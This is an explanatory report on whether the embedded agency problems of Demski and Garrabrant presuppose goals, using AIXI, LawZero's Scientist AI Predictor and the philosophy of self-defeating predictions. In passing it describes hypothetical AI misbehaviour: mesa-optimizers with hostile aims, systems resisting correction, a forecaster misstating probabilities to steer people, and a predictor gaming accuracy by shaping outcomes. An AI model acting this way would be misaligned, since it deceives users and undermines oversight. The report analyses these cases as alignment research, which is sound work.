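# Does the embedded agency problem list presuppose a goal-directed agent?

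## What are the embedded agency problem list and a pure predictor?

Embedded agency is the situation of an agent that is a physical part of the world it reasons about and acts in. People are in that situation, and so is any computer program whose output somebody reads. Most formal theories of rational choice instead treat the agent and its environment as separate systems that exchange signals. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, sorted the difficulties that arise without this separation into four groups. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) addresses a designer who wants an AI system "to achieve some real-world goal", and it describes most of the difficulties from the viewpoint of an agent pursuing such a goal.

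A pure predictor pursues no goals in the world. It returns probabilities for questions and does not choose its answers for their effects. But a real one would run on a physical computer, and people would read its answers and act on them, so it would be part of the world it describes. How much of the embedded agency list applies to it depends on how far the problems come from being inside the world rather than from having goals there.

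### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

Demski and Garrabrant introduce embedded agency with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every possible game in his head in full, and he knows what each sequence of presses would produce in any of them. Because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an atom that never changes.

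Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no function to feed inputs into. Her action is itself a fact about her environment, and since only one of her possible actions ever happens, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. She is smaller than the world and cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, whereas textbook Bayesian reasoning starts with many complete hypotheses and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. She can also change herself, and might corrupt her original goals in doing so. Finally, she consists of parts, and some of the subroutines she runs while thinking could become optimisers whose aims conflict with hers.

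Alexei's position has an exact mathematical counterpart in AIXI, an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. At step *k*, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

*k* is the current step and *m* is the last one. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program *q* represents one possible environment, and ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits.

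The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, would print exactly the observations and rewards under consideration. Each program has weight 2 to the minus ℓ(*q*), so every extra bit of length halves the weight. AIXI learns by discarding programs that fail to reproduce what it has already seen. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so their weights are in a ratio of four to one. If the shorter program prints a 1 next and the longer one prints a 0, the mixture gives the 1 a probability of 4/5.

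That sum is the predictive part of AIXI, and it doesn't depend on any preferences. Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of this kind in the 1960s as a general method of prediction that didn't involve an agent.

Everything to the left of it is used to choose the action. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end. The sums over *o* and *r* weight that total by the probability of each response from the environment, and each "max" picks the best action for a later step given what the agent will have seen by then. The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan. (The weights do not add up to one, but the missing factor is the same for every candidate action, so it does not change which one is best.) Removing the maximisation leaves a forecaster.

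Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because they are made of different, more powerful stuff than the world they deal with. AIXI is uncomputable because its predictive half sums over all programs, some of which never halt, and no computer can carry out that sum. Removing the rewards therefore does not bring AIXI inside the world. It leaves an external predictor, an idealised forecaster whose answers are not events in the world it forecasts.

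### The four features and the four groups

Demski and Garrabrant name four ways an agent like Emmy differs from one like Alexei, and each difference prompted one group of problems.

1. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. The group called decision theory is about what it means to choose the best action when no function leads from actions to results.
2. It is smaller than its environment. The group called embedded world-models is about how to model a world whose full description does not fit into the reasoner.
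3. It can reason about itself and improve itself. Robust delegation is about how an agent can make a more intelligent successor, or turn into one, that still serves the original agent's goals.
4. It consists of the same sort of parts as its environment. Subsystem alignment is about how to keep those parts from working against the whole or against one another.

The division is a convenience, and Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating its categories as separate. For example, an agent can improve itself only because it is made of parts. A world much larger than the agent might also contain copies of it, which would blur the boundary between the agent's output and the rest of the world.

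### What a pure predictor is

The opposite of a pure predictor is a goal-directed system, which favours some outcomes in the world over others and selects its outputs accordingly. A chess engine is goal-directed because it picks moves that lead to a win. A forecaster that gave a storm a probability of 90 per cent because it believed that figure would be a pure predictor. It would not be one if it believed the probability was 60 per cent but said 90 to get people off the beach.

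The natural standard for a predictor's answers is the posterior: the probabilities that result from updating a prior (the probabilities before the evidence) on data by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *h* and data *D* the rule reads

P(*h* | *D*) = P(*D* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*D*).

Suppose a bridge has a 10 per cent chance of being closed today, and the local newspaper reports a closure. The newspaper prints such a report with probability 0.8 when the bridge is closed and 0.02 when it is open. The posterior probability of a closure is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.018), or about 0.82. If the newspaper were equally likely to print the report in both cases, the probability would stay at 0.10. AIXI updates its mixture by the same rule, with a prior based on program length and the history of observations and rewards as the data.

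A training process also needs some way to grade answers. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts in such a way that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability it really holds. The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecaster who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7, the expected penalties are:

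- on saying 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- on saying 0.9: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

In general, a forecaster who believes *t* and says *p* expects a penalty of (*p* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*), which is smallest when *p* equals *t*. Some other plausible scoring rules lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for saying 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The argument for the Brier score also assumes that announcing the forecast doesn't change *t*. This assumption fails in performative prediction, where the announcement changes the chance of the event.

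How a predictor is graded bears on whether it counts as pure. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. On their account, a classifier trained to maximise log likelihood (the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, another proper scoring rule) has no goal, but one whose designer gives a class double weight has a preference. If that class turns up half the time, the classifier scores best by giving it a probability of 2/3. It is more doubtful whether this bias amounts to a preference about the world, but it shows that uneven grading can bias a system that only forecasts.

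Having goals is separate from being inside the world, so there are four possible combinations. AIXI has a goal and is outside the world, Emmy has goals and is inside it, and AIXI without the part that chooses actions is a predictor outside it. The fourth is a predictor inside the world, which is the kind someone could actually build.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is working on a pure predictor. Its Predictor is the core of a larger design called Scientist AI, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They acknowledge that the Predictor is part of the world and cite Demski and Garrabrant on the resulting modelling difficulties.

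Ordinary language models learn to continue text, and people write text for all sorts of purposes, including to deceive. LawZero wants to rewrite the sources first as records of who said what, a step it calls contextualization. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it, so only the statement that he wrote it goes into the dataset. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results are stated as plain facts. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, with its author, venue and date. Whether the author was right becomes a latent variable, which nobody has observed and the system has to infer. In the newspaper example, the dataset would contain the report, and the system would assign a probability to the bridge's closure. If the internet filled up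 with pages declaring the Earth flat, the system would learn about the people who write such pages, but not necessarily about the Earth.

The Predictor, *Q*, takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), a number between 0 and 1. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which *Q* might assign 0.05. *Q* is meant to approximate the posterior *P*ₙ, which comes from updating a prior *P*₀ on a fixed dataset of *n* records. The prior covers a vast range of causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others. Bengio and colleagues suggest favouring models with short descriptions, much as AIXI's mixture does.

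The training objective must equal zero when *Q* matches *P*ₙ on every query and be positive otherwise. It works like a proper scoring rule, except that the best possible answer is the posterior given the fixed dataset rather than the truth about the world. Here, a predictor is honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the model class and the data, with no preference about what the answers bring about. Such a predictor can still be wrong, because thin data or a bad prior would make *P*ₙ mistaken, and with limited computing power *Q* will only roughly approximate *P*ₙ. *Q* must also keep no memory from one query to the next, and its training must never reward it for the consequences of its answers, a property that LawZero calls consequence invariance.

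A single pass through a neural network is fast, but its output can be incoherent, so the design adds a second trained component, the Explainer, which generates latent statements that might be relevant to a question. *Q* then assigns probabilities to them. For the question of whether a commuter will be late, the Explainer might generate the statement that the bridge is closed. Suppose *Q* assigns a probability of 0.82 to the closure, and a probability of lateness of 0.9 if the bridge is closed and 0.2 if it is open. The combined answer is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77. Real questions depend on too many unseen facts to compute an exact sum, so the system would instead sample several small sets of statements and average the results.

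Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed something, the Explainer must include the claim itself among the statements it proposes. Without this rule, *Q* could do well in training by learning only what people tend to say. Apart from this rule, the Explainer does not have to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues call the two components the generator and the estimator, and compare them to an untrusted prover and a verifier who checks each step.

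Users reach *Q* only through the Scaffold, the surrounding code that calls *Q* and decides what to release. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and *Q* puts the chance at 55 per cent. Before releasing that figure, the Scaffold has *Q* estimate the probability of serious harm if the user gets the answer, and again if the user gets nothing. The chance of harm from release is 30 per cent, which is far too high, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. The Scaffold therefore selects outputs by their consequences, under criteria that its designers write down and others can audit. It may also call on an untrusted AI agent, in which case the whole system can be an agent, so the label "pure predictor" applies only to *Q*.

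Scientist AI is still a design. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and they have not tested whether current training methods would give *Q* the abilities of a language model. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components. Backing of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany followed in September, according to the news site BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that November. LawZero's research page describes the system as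 being built, and the experiments presented there use existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Claims about how the Predictor behaves are therefore deductions from its specification, and nobody has yet published measurements of a finished one.

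## Where does the original list assume a goal?

Three of the four features of embedded agents that Demski and Garrabrant name do not require a goal. A computer that forecasts the weather has all three. Heat from its processors warms the air outside the building, so it affects the atmosphere by a route that nobody designed as an output. It is also much smaller than the atmosphere and made of ordinary matter. The fourth feature is the ability to reason about itself and improve itself. A program can reason about itself without a goal, but "improve" implies a standard. That standard could be accuracy, in which case a forecasting program improves when it replaces its rainfall routine with one that makes smaller errors.

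Demski and Garrabrant define three of the four groups of problems in terms of a goal. Decision theory is about "embedded optimization", which requires something to optimise, such as reward. In robust delegation, the successor is meant to help the first agent "optimize its goals". Subsystem alignment is about how to be "one unified agent". In their example, an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent that only wants to make money, and the sub-agent proposes destroying the world to make more money.

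Only the embedded world-models group doesn't assume a goal. Near the end of the paper, Demski and Garrabrant describe this group as "how to think at all" and put the difficulties in order. They say we don't know how to think about an environment larger than ourselves. If we did, we still wouldn't know how to think about the consequences of actions in it, then about what we want, and finally how to choose actions that reliably get it. The problem of thinking comes before any mention of acting or wanting, so a system that did neither would still have it.

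### A test for each problem

These definitions are a coarse guide, since each group contains several problems. Earlier work from the same institute (MIRI) suggests a finer one. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Nate Soares (2015) split the task of an intelligent system into two problems. In the induction problem, the system has to work out from its observations what kind of universe it is in. In the interaction problem, it has to achieve goals in that universe.

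For a system outside its world, both problems have an exact form. A predictor *A* facing Solomonoff's induction problem gets the score

$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M \rangle} \, S_M(A)$$

and an agent facing Hutter's interaction problem gets the score

$$LH(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M \rangle} \, R_M(A)$$

*M* is a possible environment, and its weight depends on its length in bits, ⟨*M*⟩, as in AIXI's mixture. *S* is the logarithmic score of the predictions. A predictor that gives a probability of 0.8 to the next bit being 1 adds log 0.8, or about −0.22, to its score if the bit is 1, and log 0.2, or about −1.61, if it is 0. *R* is the agent's total reward. The environments in the second formula also have to respond to actions and give rewards, but otherwise the formulas differ only in the last term, which is where the goal comes in. Replacing reward with accuracy there turns the agent's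 problem into the predictor's.

Neither formula works as it stands for a system inside the world, because both treat the system as separate from its environment. Soares left the embedded version of each as an open problem, but could state the induction problem without mentioning interaction.

We can use the same swap to test the problems on the 2018 list. If a problem still makes sense after we delete the goal from its statement, it doesn't need a goal. If it doesn't, we can put accuracy in the goal's place. A problem that still makes no sense depends on preferences.

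The Heating Up game, an example from Soares, combines a problem about choosing with a problem about modelling a world that one's own thinking changes. Only the first needs a goal. In the game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or try to take all ten by cracking the box open, which requires a very long computation. A thermometer in the box triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Without the prizes, no choice is better or worse than another. But a predictor running next to the box would still have to allow for the heat of its own computation when predicting whether the box will destroy itself.

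Only the reasoner's own goal has to be deleted. Other people in the world keep theirs, since a predictor has to forecast the behavior of people who have goals. Accuracy has to be added as a standard for grading answers, not as a result for the system to bring about. Soares asks whether an embedded predictor should score better for making its environment easier to predict. If so, accuracy would be another goal, and a traffic forecaster could earn an excellent score by getting every road closed.

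It may also be unclear when a system has a goal. According to *Agency is Frame-Dependent* (2025), whether a system pursues a goal depends on an arbitrary prior choice of what counts as meaningful goal pursuit. That would be a serious difficulty for a test of machines. Testing problem statements, as this report does, is easier, but the same difficulty arises in deciding whether a particular machine is a predictor.

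The table covers the problems that Demski and Garrabrant list at the start of their four main sections, and uses their wording where they define one. High-level and multi-level models share a row. The test and the classification are this report's own, and several rows are open to dispute.

| Problem | Group | Result | A predictor's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Decision theory | No goal needed | What would happen if something occurred that will not occur? |
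| Logical counterfactuals | Decision theory | No goal needed | What would follow if a program gave an output that it provably does not give? |
| Reasoning about other agents | Decision theory | No goal needed | What will other reasoners do, including those that model the predictor? |
| Realizability (the true world is among the hypotheses) | World-models | No goal needed | How can a system learn when none of its hypotheses is true? |
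| Logical uncertainty | World-models | No goal needed | How probable is a consequence that the system has had no time to work out? |
| High-level and multi-level models | World-models | No goal needed | How does a model made of tables and chairs fit with one made of atoms? |
| Naturalized induction | World-models | No goal needed | How can a system learn a world-model that includes itself as a physical part? |
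| Anthropic reasoning | World-models | No goal needed | What should a system conclude if the world may contain copies of it? |
| Benign induction | Subsystem alignment | No goal needed | How can a learner keep agents inside its hypotheses from distorting its predictions? |
| Transparency | Subsystem alignment | No goal needed | What are the parts of the system computing? |
| Newcomblike problems (the world contains copies or models of the reasoner) | Decision theory | Works with accuracy | Which answer is right when a model of the predictor affects the outcome? |
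| Coordination | Decision theory | Works with accuracy | How can two predictors both be right when each has to forecast the other's answer? |
| Ontological crises (old concepts do not fit a better model) | World-models | Works with accuracy | What is the right answer to a question whose terms match nothing in the model? |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about something smarter than oneself) | Robust delegation | Works with accuracy | When should a predictor trust a later version whose answers it cannot work out? |
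| Tiling (keeping goals the same across successors) | Robust delegation | Works with accuracy | Will each later version keep the same standard of accuracy? |
| Goodhart's law (a measure becomes unreliable under pressure) | Robust delegation | Works with accuracy | Does a better training score still mean more accurate answers? |
| Informed oversight | Robust delegation | Works with accuracy | Can a weaker checker tell whether a stronger predictor is accurate? |
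| Benign optimization | Subsystem alignment | Works with accuracy | Can a search for accurate predictors avoid producing hostile ones? |
| Mesa-optimizers (products of a search that have objectives of their own) | Subsystem alignment | Works with accuracy | Is a part that scores well for accuracy pursuing something else? |
| Extortion | Decision theory | Needs preferences | None: a threat only works on someone who prefers some outcomes to others |
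| Logical updatelessness | Decision theory | Needs preferences | None: the problem is which commitments would bring the best results |
| Value loading (giving a successor the right values) | Robust delegation | Needs preferences | None: a predictor has no aims into which anyone could load values |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | Robust delegation | Needs preferences | None: without a goal there is no incentive to resist |

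Ten of the 23 rows need no goal, nine work with accuracy as the standard, and four need preferences. Five of the six world-models rows need no goal, as the description of world-models suggests. Robust delegation has no such row, because its problems are about whether a later agent will serve an earlier one's purposes, but four of its six rows still make sense with accuracy as the standard.

Decision theory is less uniform than its definition implies. Three of its seven rows need no goal, since what would happen in a hypothetical case and what other reasoners will do are questions of fact. Coordination is one of these rows. If two forecasters each have to predict whether the other will say "yes" or "no", both are right when their answers match and both are wrong otherwise, so they have a coordination problem in which only accuracy is at stake.

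Logical updatelessness is about how to commit in advance to a policy while still unsure what follows from one's own beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant give an example of such a commitment in which one player has a preference and the other only forecasts. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability that it is high. Bob is scored by a proper scoring rule, so he does best by stating what he believes. Alice loses more the higher his probability is, and she would do better on average by committing beforehand never to show her card. Bob has no use for such a commitment, though this might not hold for a predictor whose forecasts, unlike his, change the facts.

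Benign induction is in the group about keeping an agent's parts in line, but it doesn't require the whole system to be an agent. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* poses the problem for Solomonoff's method, which only predicts. Value loading does assume a goal, because it means getting a system to pursue what people want. Predictors will often have to estimate what people want, but that is a forecast like any other, and they can make it without pursuing what people want.

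### Rows open to dispute

Demski and Garrabrant describe ontological crises in two ways. They first describe them as cases where one's model, or even one's goal, turns out to use concepts that do not match the real world. This description does not require a goal, because a mismatch in the model is enough. They later describe them as cases where things we value are missing from a better model, and this description does require values.

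Soares ties a closely related problem, ontology identification, to goals. Suppose an agent's score is the amount of diamond it makes, with diamond defined as carbon atoms that each bond to four others. To compute the score, somebody has to find the carbon atoms in a world-model that may contain only quantum states. A geologist who asks a predictor how much diamond lies under a hill creates the same difficulty without giving the predictor a goal. A harder case is a chemist in 1780 asking how much caloric, the fluid then supposed to carry heat, is in a kettle. Since a better theory has no caloric in it, the answer might be zero, a quantity of heat, or that the question rests on a mistake, and a scoring rule can't determine which answer the chemist needs. For a predictor, the troublesome concepts come from the question instead of the goal, so the problem belongs with those that still arise when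 accuracy replaces the goal. The problem also probably has little to do with being embedded, since an agent outside its world could be just as wrong about what the world contains.

Whether corrigibility assumes a goal depends even more on the wording. In the 2018 list, it is the problem of getting a successor to allow changes to itself despite an incentive to resist them. An agent has that incentive because a changed version might stop pursuing its present goal. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, used the same name for the question of what sort of reasoning can reflect the fact that an agent is incomplete and may have dangerous flaws. That question doesn't assume a goal, because a predictor with a bad prior or too little data also has to allow for its own defects, even if it has no reason to stop anyone from fixing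 them.

The difference is reversed for counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that always identifies the best action according to a set of preferences, while Demski and Garrabrant introduce the general problem by asking what would happen if the sun suddenly went out. The row would need at least accuracy in place of the goal under the earlier wording.

The agenda by Soares and Fallenstein is about building agents that reliably pursue the goals people give them, but at least eight of its fourteen technical problems are stated without mentioning a goal, preference or incentive. One of these, Vingean reflection, is the problem of how agents can reason reliably about agents smarter than themselves. By 2018 it was defined as trusting that a future self will apply its intelligence to our goals. Some of the goals in the later list therefore look like a way of presenting the problems,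 not an essential part of them.

There is also an argument for moving realizability the other way, into the rows that depend on a goal. A reader commenting on *Embedded World-Models*, the instalment of the original series on that group, cites the Conant-Ashby theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. On this view, the size of the model matters because an agent with an inadequate model will choose worse actions.

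That is a good reason for agents to worry, but Demski and Garrabrant also list possible harms that involve no action: the posterior can oscillate forever, the probabilities can be badly calibrated, and estimates of latent variables can be wrong. Errors about latent variables would be especially bad for the Scientist AI Predictor, which has to infer whether the claims in its records are true. The comment is still right that realizability matters more for an agent. AIXI's mixture has a guarantee for its predictions even without realizability, but the known guarantees for AIXI's actions require it.

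### One concept or several problems

Demski and Garrabrant insist that the four groups are subproblems of a single concept, which is a reason not to divide the list at all. Someone who notices that umbrellas and rain go together might carry an umbrella to make it rain. This is a form of Goodhart's law, so it belongs to robust delegation, but avoiding it requires getting the counterfactuals right. Problems with world-models also lead to problems with delegation. A reasoner too small for proper Bayesian updating may act on Tuesday in ways that conflict with what it did on Monday, so it needs some way to trust its future self. If one idea would solve all of these problems, a separate list for predictors might make that idea harder to find.

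But the dependence is mostly one-way. A predictor's problems can be part of the agent's problems without depending on the rest. Someone who wants rain has to know whether umbrellas cause it, but it's possible to study that question without wanting rain. Soares and Fallenstein likewise thought that a good theory of counterfactuals required a theory of logical uncertainty, which needs no goal.

The common concept need not involve a goal either. Demski and Garrabrant find that all four groups involve the lack of a clean boundary between the reasoner and the world, and a predictor lacks one too. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* instead proposes that the problems mostly reduce to abstraction, which means throwing away detail, as when a description of a gas leaves out the individual particles. The post illustrates this idea but does not try to prove it. If it is correct, the problems would share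 a root that also applies to predictors, since they too have to leave out most of the world.

### Where the list came from

MIRI wrote the list to understand agency, so goals appear throughout it. *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the afterword to the original series, presents the problems as an intellectual puzzle rather than a strategy for making AI safe. The stated worry is that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, and that developers may still be using them when they build powerful optimisers. The afterword also warns against linking each problem directly to a particular failure. The same caution applies to the table, where each row describes a gap in the theory, not a forecast that a predictor will fail in that way.

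The paper does discuss systems without goals, but as parts of an agent or of its surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant consider a house-building agent that searches through ways to make stairs instead of creating a sub-agent that cares about stairs. They doubt that this is a stable solution, because powerful optimisers found by a search would have an incentive to become agents. They also imagine a predictor that tells an agent what the agent will do. If several predictions would come true once announced, the predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to announce. They ask what the agent should do about this, but do not ask how a predictor without preferences would choose.

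They call the list largely a refactoring of the Agent Foundations agenda. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced that agenda with six supporting papers, on corrigibility, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, realistic world-models and value learning. Soares separated induction from interaction in the paper on world-models. All six topics are in the table, but none of the papers is about subsystem alignment.

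Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that they thought researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with aligned systems in particular, and that people could not safely leave to AI. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, mainly because many people were already working on it. These criteria are sensible for choosing research projects, but they do not produce a complete list of the problems of being inside the world. Demski and Garrabrant add that both lists came from considering which aspects of real-world optimisation seemed most confusing. A list made this way would be full of problems that involve goals, whether or not embeddedness requires them, and it could easily miss a problem that is most visible in a system without goals.

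Demski and Garrabrant illustrate self-reference with someone drawing a map of the final route of an unfinished road. The construction team will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate. The mapmaker's only aim is accuracy, so this is the paper's closest example to a predictor's own problem. Yet self-reference is not an item in any of the four lists. According to a note under *Embedded World-Models*, Demski added the material on it after that instalment had appeared.

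## Does being inside the world limit a predictor that has no goals?

Being inside the world limits a predictor that has no goals in at least one way. It can be unable to correctly answer a question that has a definite answer, even though a predictor outside the world could answer it easily. The mapmaker has this problem because the builders will read the map and put the road somewhere else. Philosophers studied such cases long before Demski and Garrabrant did. They mostly wanted to know whether people could have free will if physics fixed everything in advance, but their examples are relevant here because the predictors in them usually have no stake in what happens.

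### External and embedded predictability

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the entire future. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, argued that it matters whether such an intellect is itself part of nature. They start with a deterministic universe *U*, in which a law-like function *f*ᴸ takes the state at one time to the state at any later time:

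$$U_t = f_L(U_0)$$

Rummens and Cuypers distinguished external from embedded predictability nine years before Demski and Garrabrant published their list. A universe *U* is externally predictable if an observer who is not part of *U*, and who knows *U*₀ and *f*ᴸ perfectly, could predict every future event in it. Rummens and Cuypers assume that determinism implies this. Embedded predictability requires that some subsystem of *U*, such as a very powerful computer, can predict every future event in *U*. They argue that this fails even in a deterministic universe.

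Rummens and Cuypers ask whether a computer could predict everything in the universe around it. They let the computer hold unlimited information, know the initial conditions exactly and finish any calculation in a finite time. No real computer could do this, because it can't measure every particle exactly or store a number with infinitely many digits. But these assumptions ensure that any remaining failure has nothing to do with the predictor being smaller than its world.

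### A device that does the opposite

Suppose that at time *t*₀ someone asks a predictor what another system will choose at a later time *t*₂. The system's choice, *A*, will be either 0 or 1. At a time *t*₁ in between, the predictor has to print its prediction *P*, also 0 or 1, on a slip of paper.

1. The predictor's task is to print the number that the system will choose, so that *P* = *A*.
2. The system learns what is on the slip before it chooses.
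3. The system always does the opposite of any prediction it learns about, so *A* = not-*P*.
4. The predictor's task has therefore become *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution.

Suppose a system is shown a slip predicting whether it will choose 0 or 1, and it always chooses the other number. Rummens and Cuypers call such a system contrapredictive. It could be a voter who hates being predictable, but it could equally be a machine. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box with two lights that flashes green when it receives the prediction "red" and red when it receives the prediction "green".

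The universe is still deterministic. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. It will print 0, the box will choose 1, and anyone who knows the set-up can work this out in advance. Even the predictor can work this out, but if it printed 1 instead, the box would choose 0.

An external predictor doesn't have this difficulty. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. Let *g* and *h* be the functions by which the initial state fixes the slip and the choice, and let *P*\* be the external predictor's answer. The external case is

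$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0), \qquad P^* = A$$

These are three equations in three unknowns, so *P*\* can take whatever value *A* has. For the embedded predictor, the third equation is *P* = *A*, which leaves three equations in only two unknowns. The laws of the universe already fix both values, so the prediction is correct only if they happen to match.

The box also can't do the opposite of what the external predictor predicts. *P*\* equals *A* by definition, so the box would have to do the opposite of what it does.

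### Speed and secrecy

More information about the box wouldn't help the predictor, which already has a complete description of how the box works. The predictor could instead make a second prediction and keep it hidden. It would print 0, compute that the box will respond with 1, and record 1 as its answer. That answer is correct as long as the box can't read it. If the box can, the predictor needs a third prediction, and if the box can read that too, a fourth.

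Rummens and Cuypers disagree with philosophers who concluded that the faster calculator would win this race. If each step takes time, someone can always pair the predictor with a faster box. If both are infinitely fast, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 and never settle. If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it can wait until the box has no time left to react, but then it is hardly predicting. Fixing *t*₁ in advance rules out this last option.

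A predictor inside the world can be right about a contrary box if it keeps its answer secret, so that the answer has no effect on the box. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) gives the example of Alice predicting Bob's behavior. She can seal her prediction in an envelope that he opens only afterwards, or give him an encrypted copy and hold back the key. Whether the answer affects the box therefore matters more than whether the predictor is inside the world. But people usually want a forecast before the event, so a predictor that only gave sealed answers would be of little use.

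The box is an extreme case. In general, the system's choice is some function of the prediction, *A* = *f*(*P*), so a prediction is correct only if *P* = *f*(*P*). Rummens and Cuypers describe a fatalist system that always does what is predicted, so every prediction about it is correct. They consider it an exception and expect most such equations to have no solution.

That seems too pessimistic. With two possible answers there are four functions: always 0, always 1, the same as the prediction, and the opposite of it. Only the last has no solution. With *n* possible answers, the share of functions with no solution is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is 0.25 for two answers, about 0.35 for ten, and below 0.37 for any *n*. This counts every function equally, and the ones that matter in practice may be unusual. A solution is more likely to exist when the answer is a probability, because a figure between 0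 and 1 may still be correct after the predictor announces it.

Many predictions have almost no effect on the events they predict. Rummens and Cuypers note that gravity has unlimited range, so even physically calculating Jupiter's orbit disturbs the orbit, but too little to matter to astronomers. Ismael finds that the effect is also negligible for the tides in New Zealand, but not for elections or the stock market, where people act on published predictions.

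### The debate from 1950 to the 1970s

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that prediction has limits even in classical physics. Like Rummens and Cuypers, he separated determinism from what a predictor inside the world can do. Popper's predictor has to predict its own future, and one of his arguments was that it can't contain enough information about itself. Another used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. Popper inferred that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to settle a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could refuse all mathematical questions and print an error message, and that this response would be perfectly predictable.

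According to notes quoted in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, Gödel believed that a complete theory of human behavior should be possible. A mischievous person who learned the theory could act to refute it, so he concluded that no mischievous person would ever learn it.

Starting in 1960, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay asked what would happen if the brain worked like clockwork and a computer could predict a person's behavior from the brain's state. Learning the prediction would change the brain, so the prediction would no longer describe it correctly. MacKay concluded that a choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. But as Rummens and Cuypers explain, he counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not the person heard and believed it. That condition is odd, because hearing a prediction can affect what a person does.

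Michael Scriven introduced the contrary chooser in 1965 and claimed that it revealed an essential unpredictability in human behavior. In his version, nobody reveals the prediction. The chooser has the same information and abilities as the predictor, works out the prediction independently, and does the opposite. Scriven inferred that the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. According to Rummens and Cuypers, this confuses what the information implies with what somebody inside the world can deduce from it. The information does imply the choice, and an external observer could deduce it. David Lewis and Jane Richardson answered Scriven in 1966 with the argument about calculating speed. The debate faded during the 1970s without a clear result.

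### Is embedding really the cause?

Philosophers took up the puzzle again after 2009, and they disagree about why the predictor fails. Some of their explanations have little to do with the predictor being inside the world. If those explanations are right, the failure isn't specific to embedded predictors.

Rummens and Cuypers argue that a perfect predictor and a working contrary device can't coexist because the prediction is a physical event, and so is part of the chain of causes it describes. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the puzzle requires this, but doesn't think it explains why the two can't coexist. He looks for the explanation in the nature of physical laws. On the view he defends, laws are summaries of everything that ever happens, so a predictor can't know all of them while there is still a contrary device in its future.

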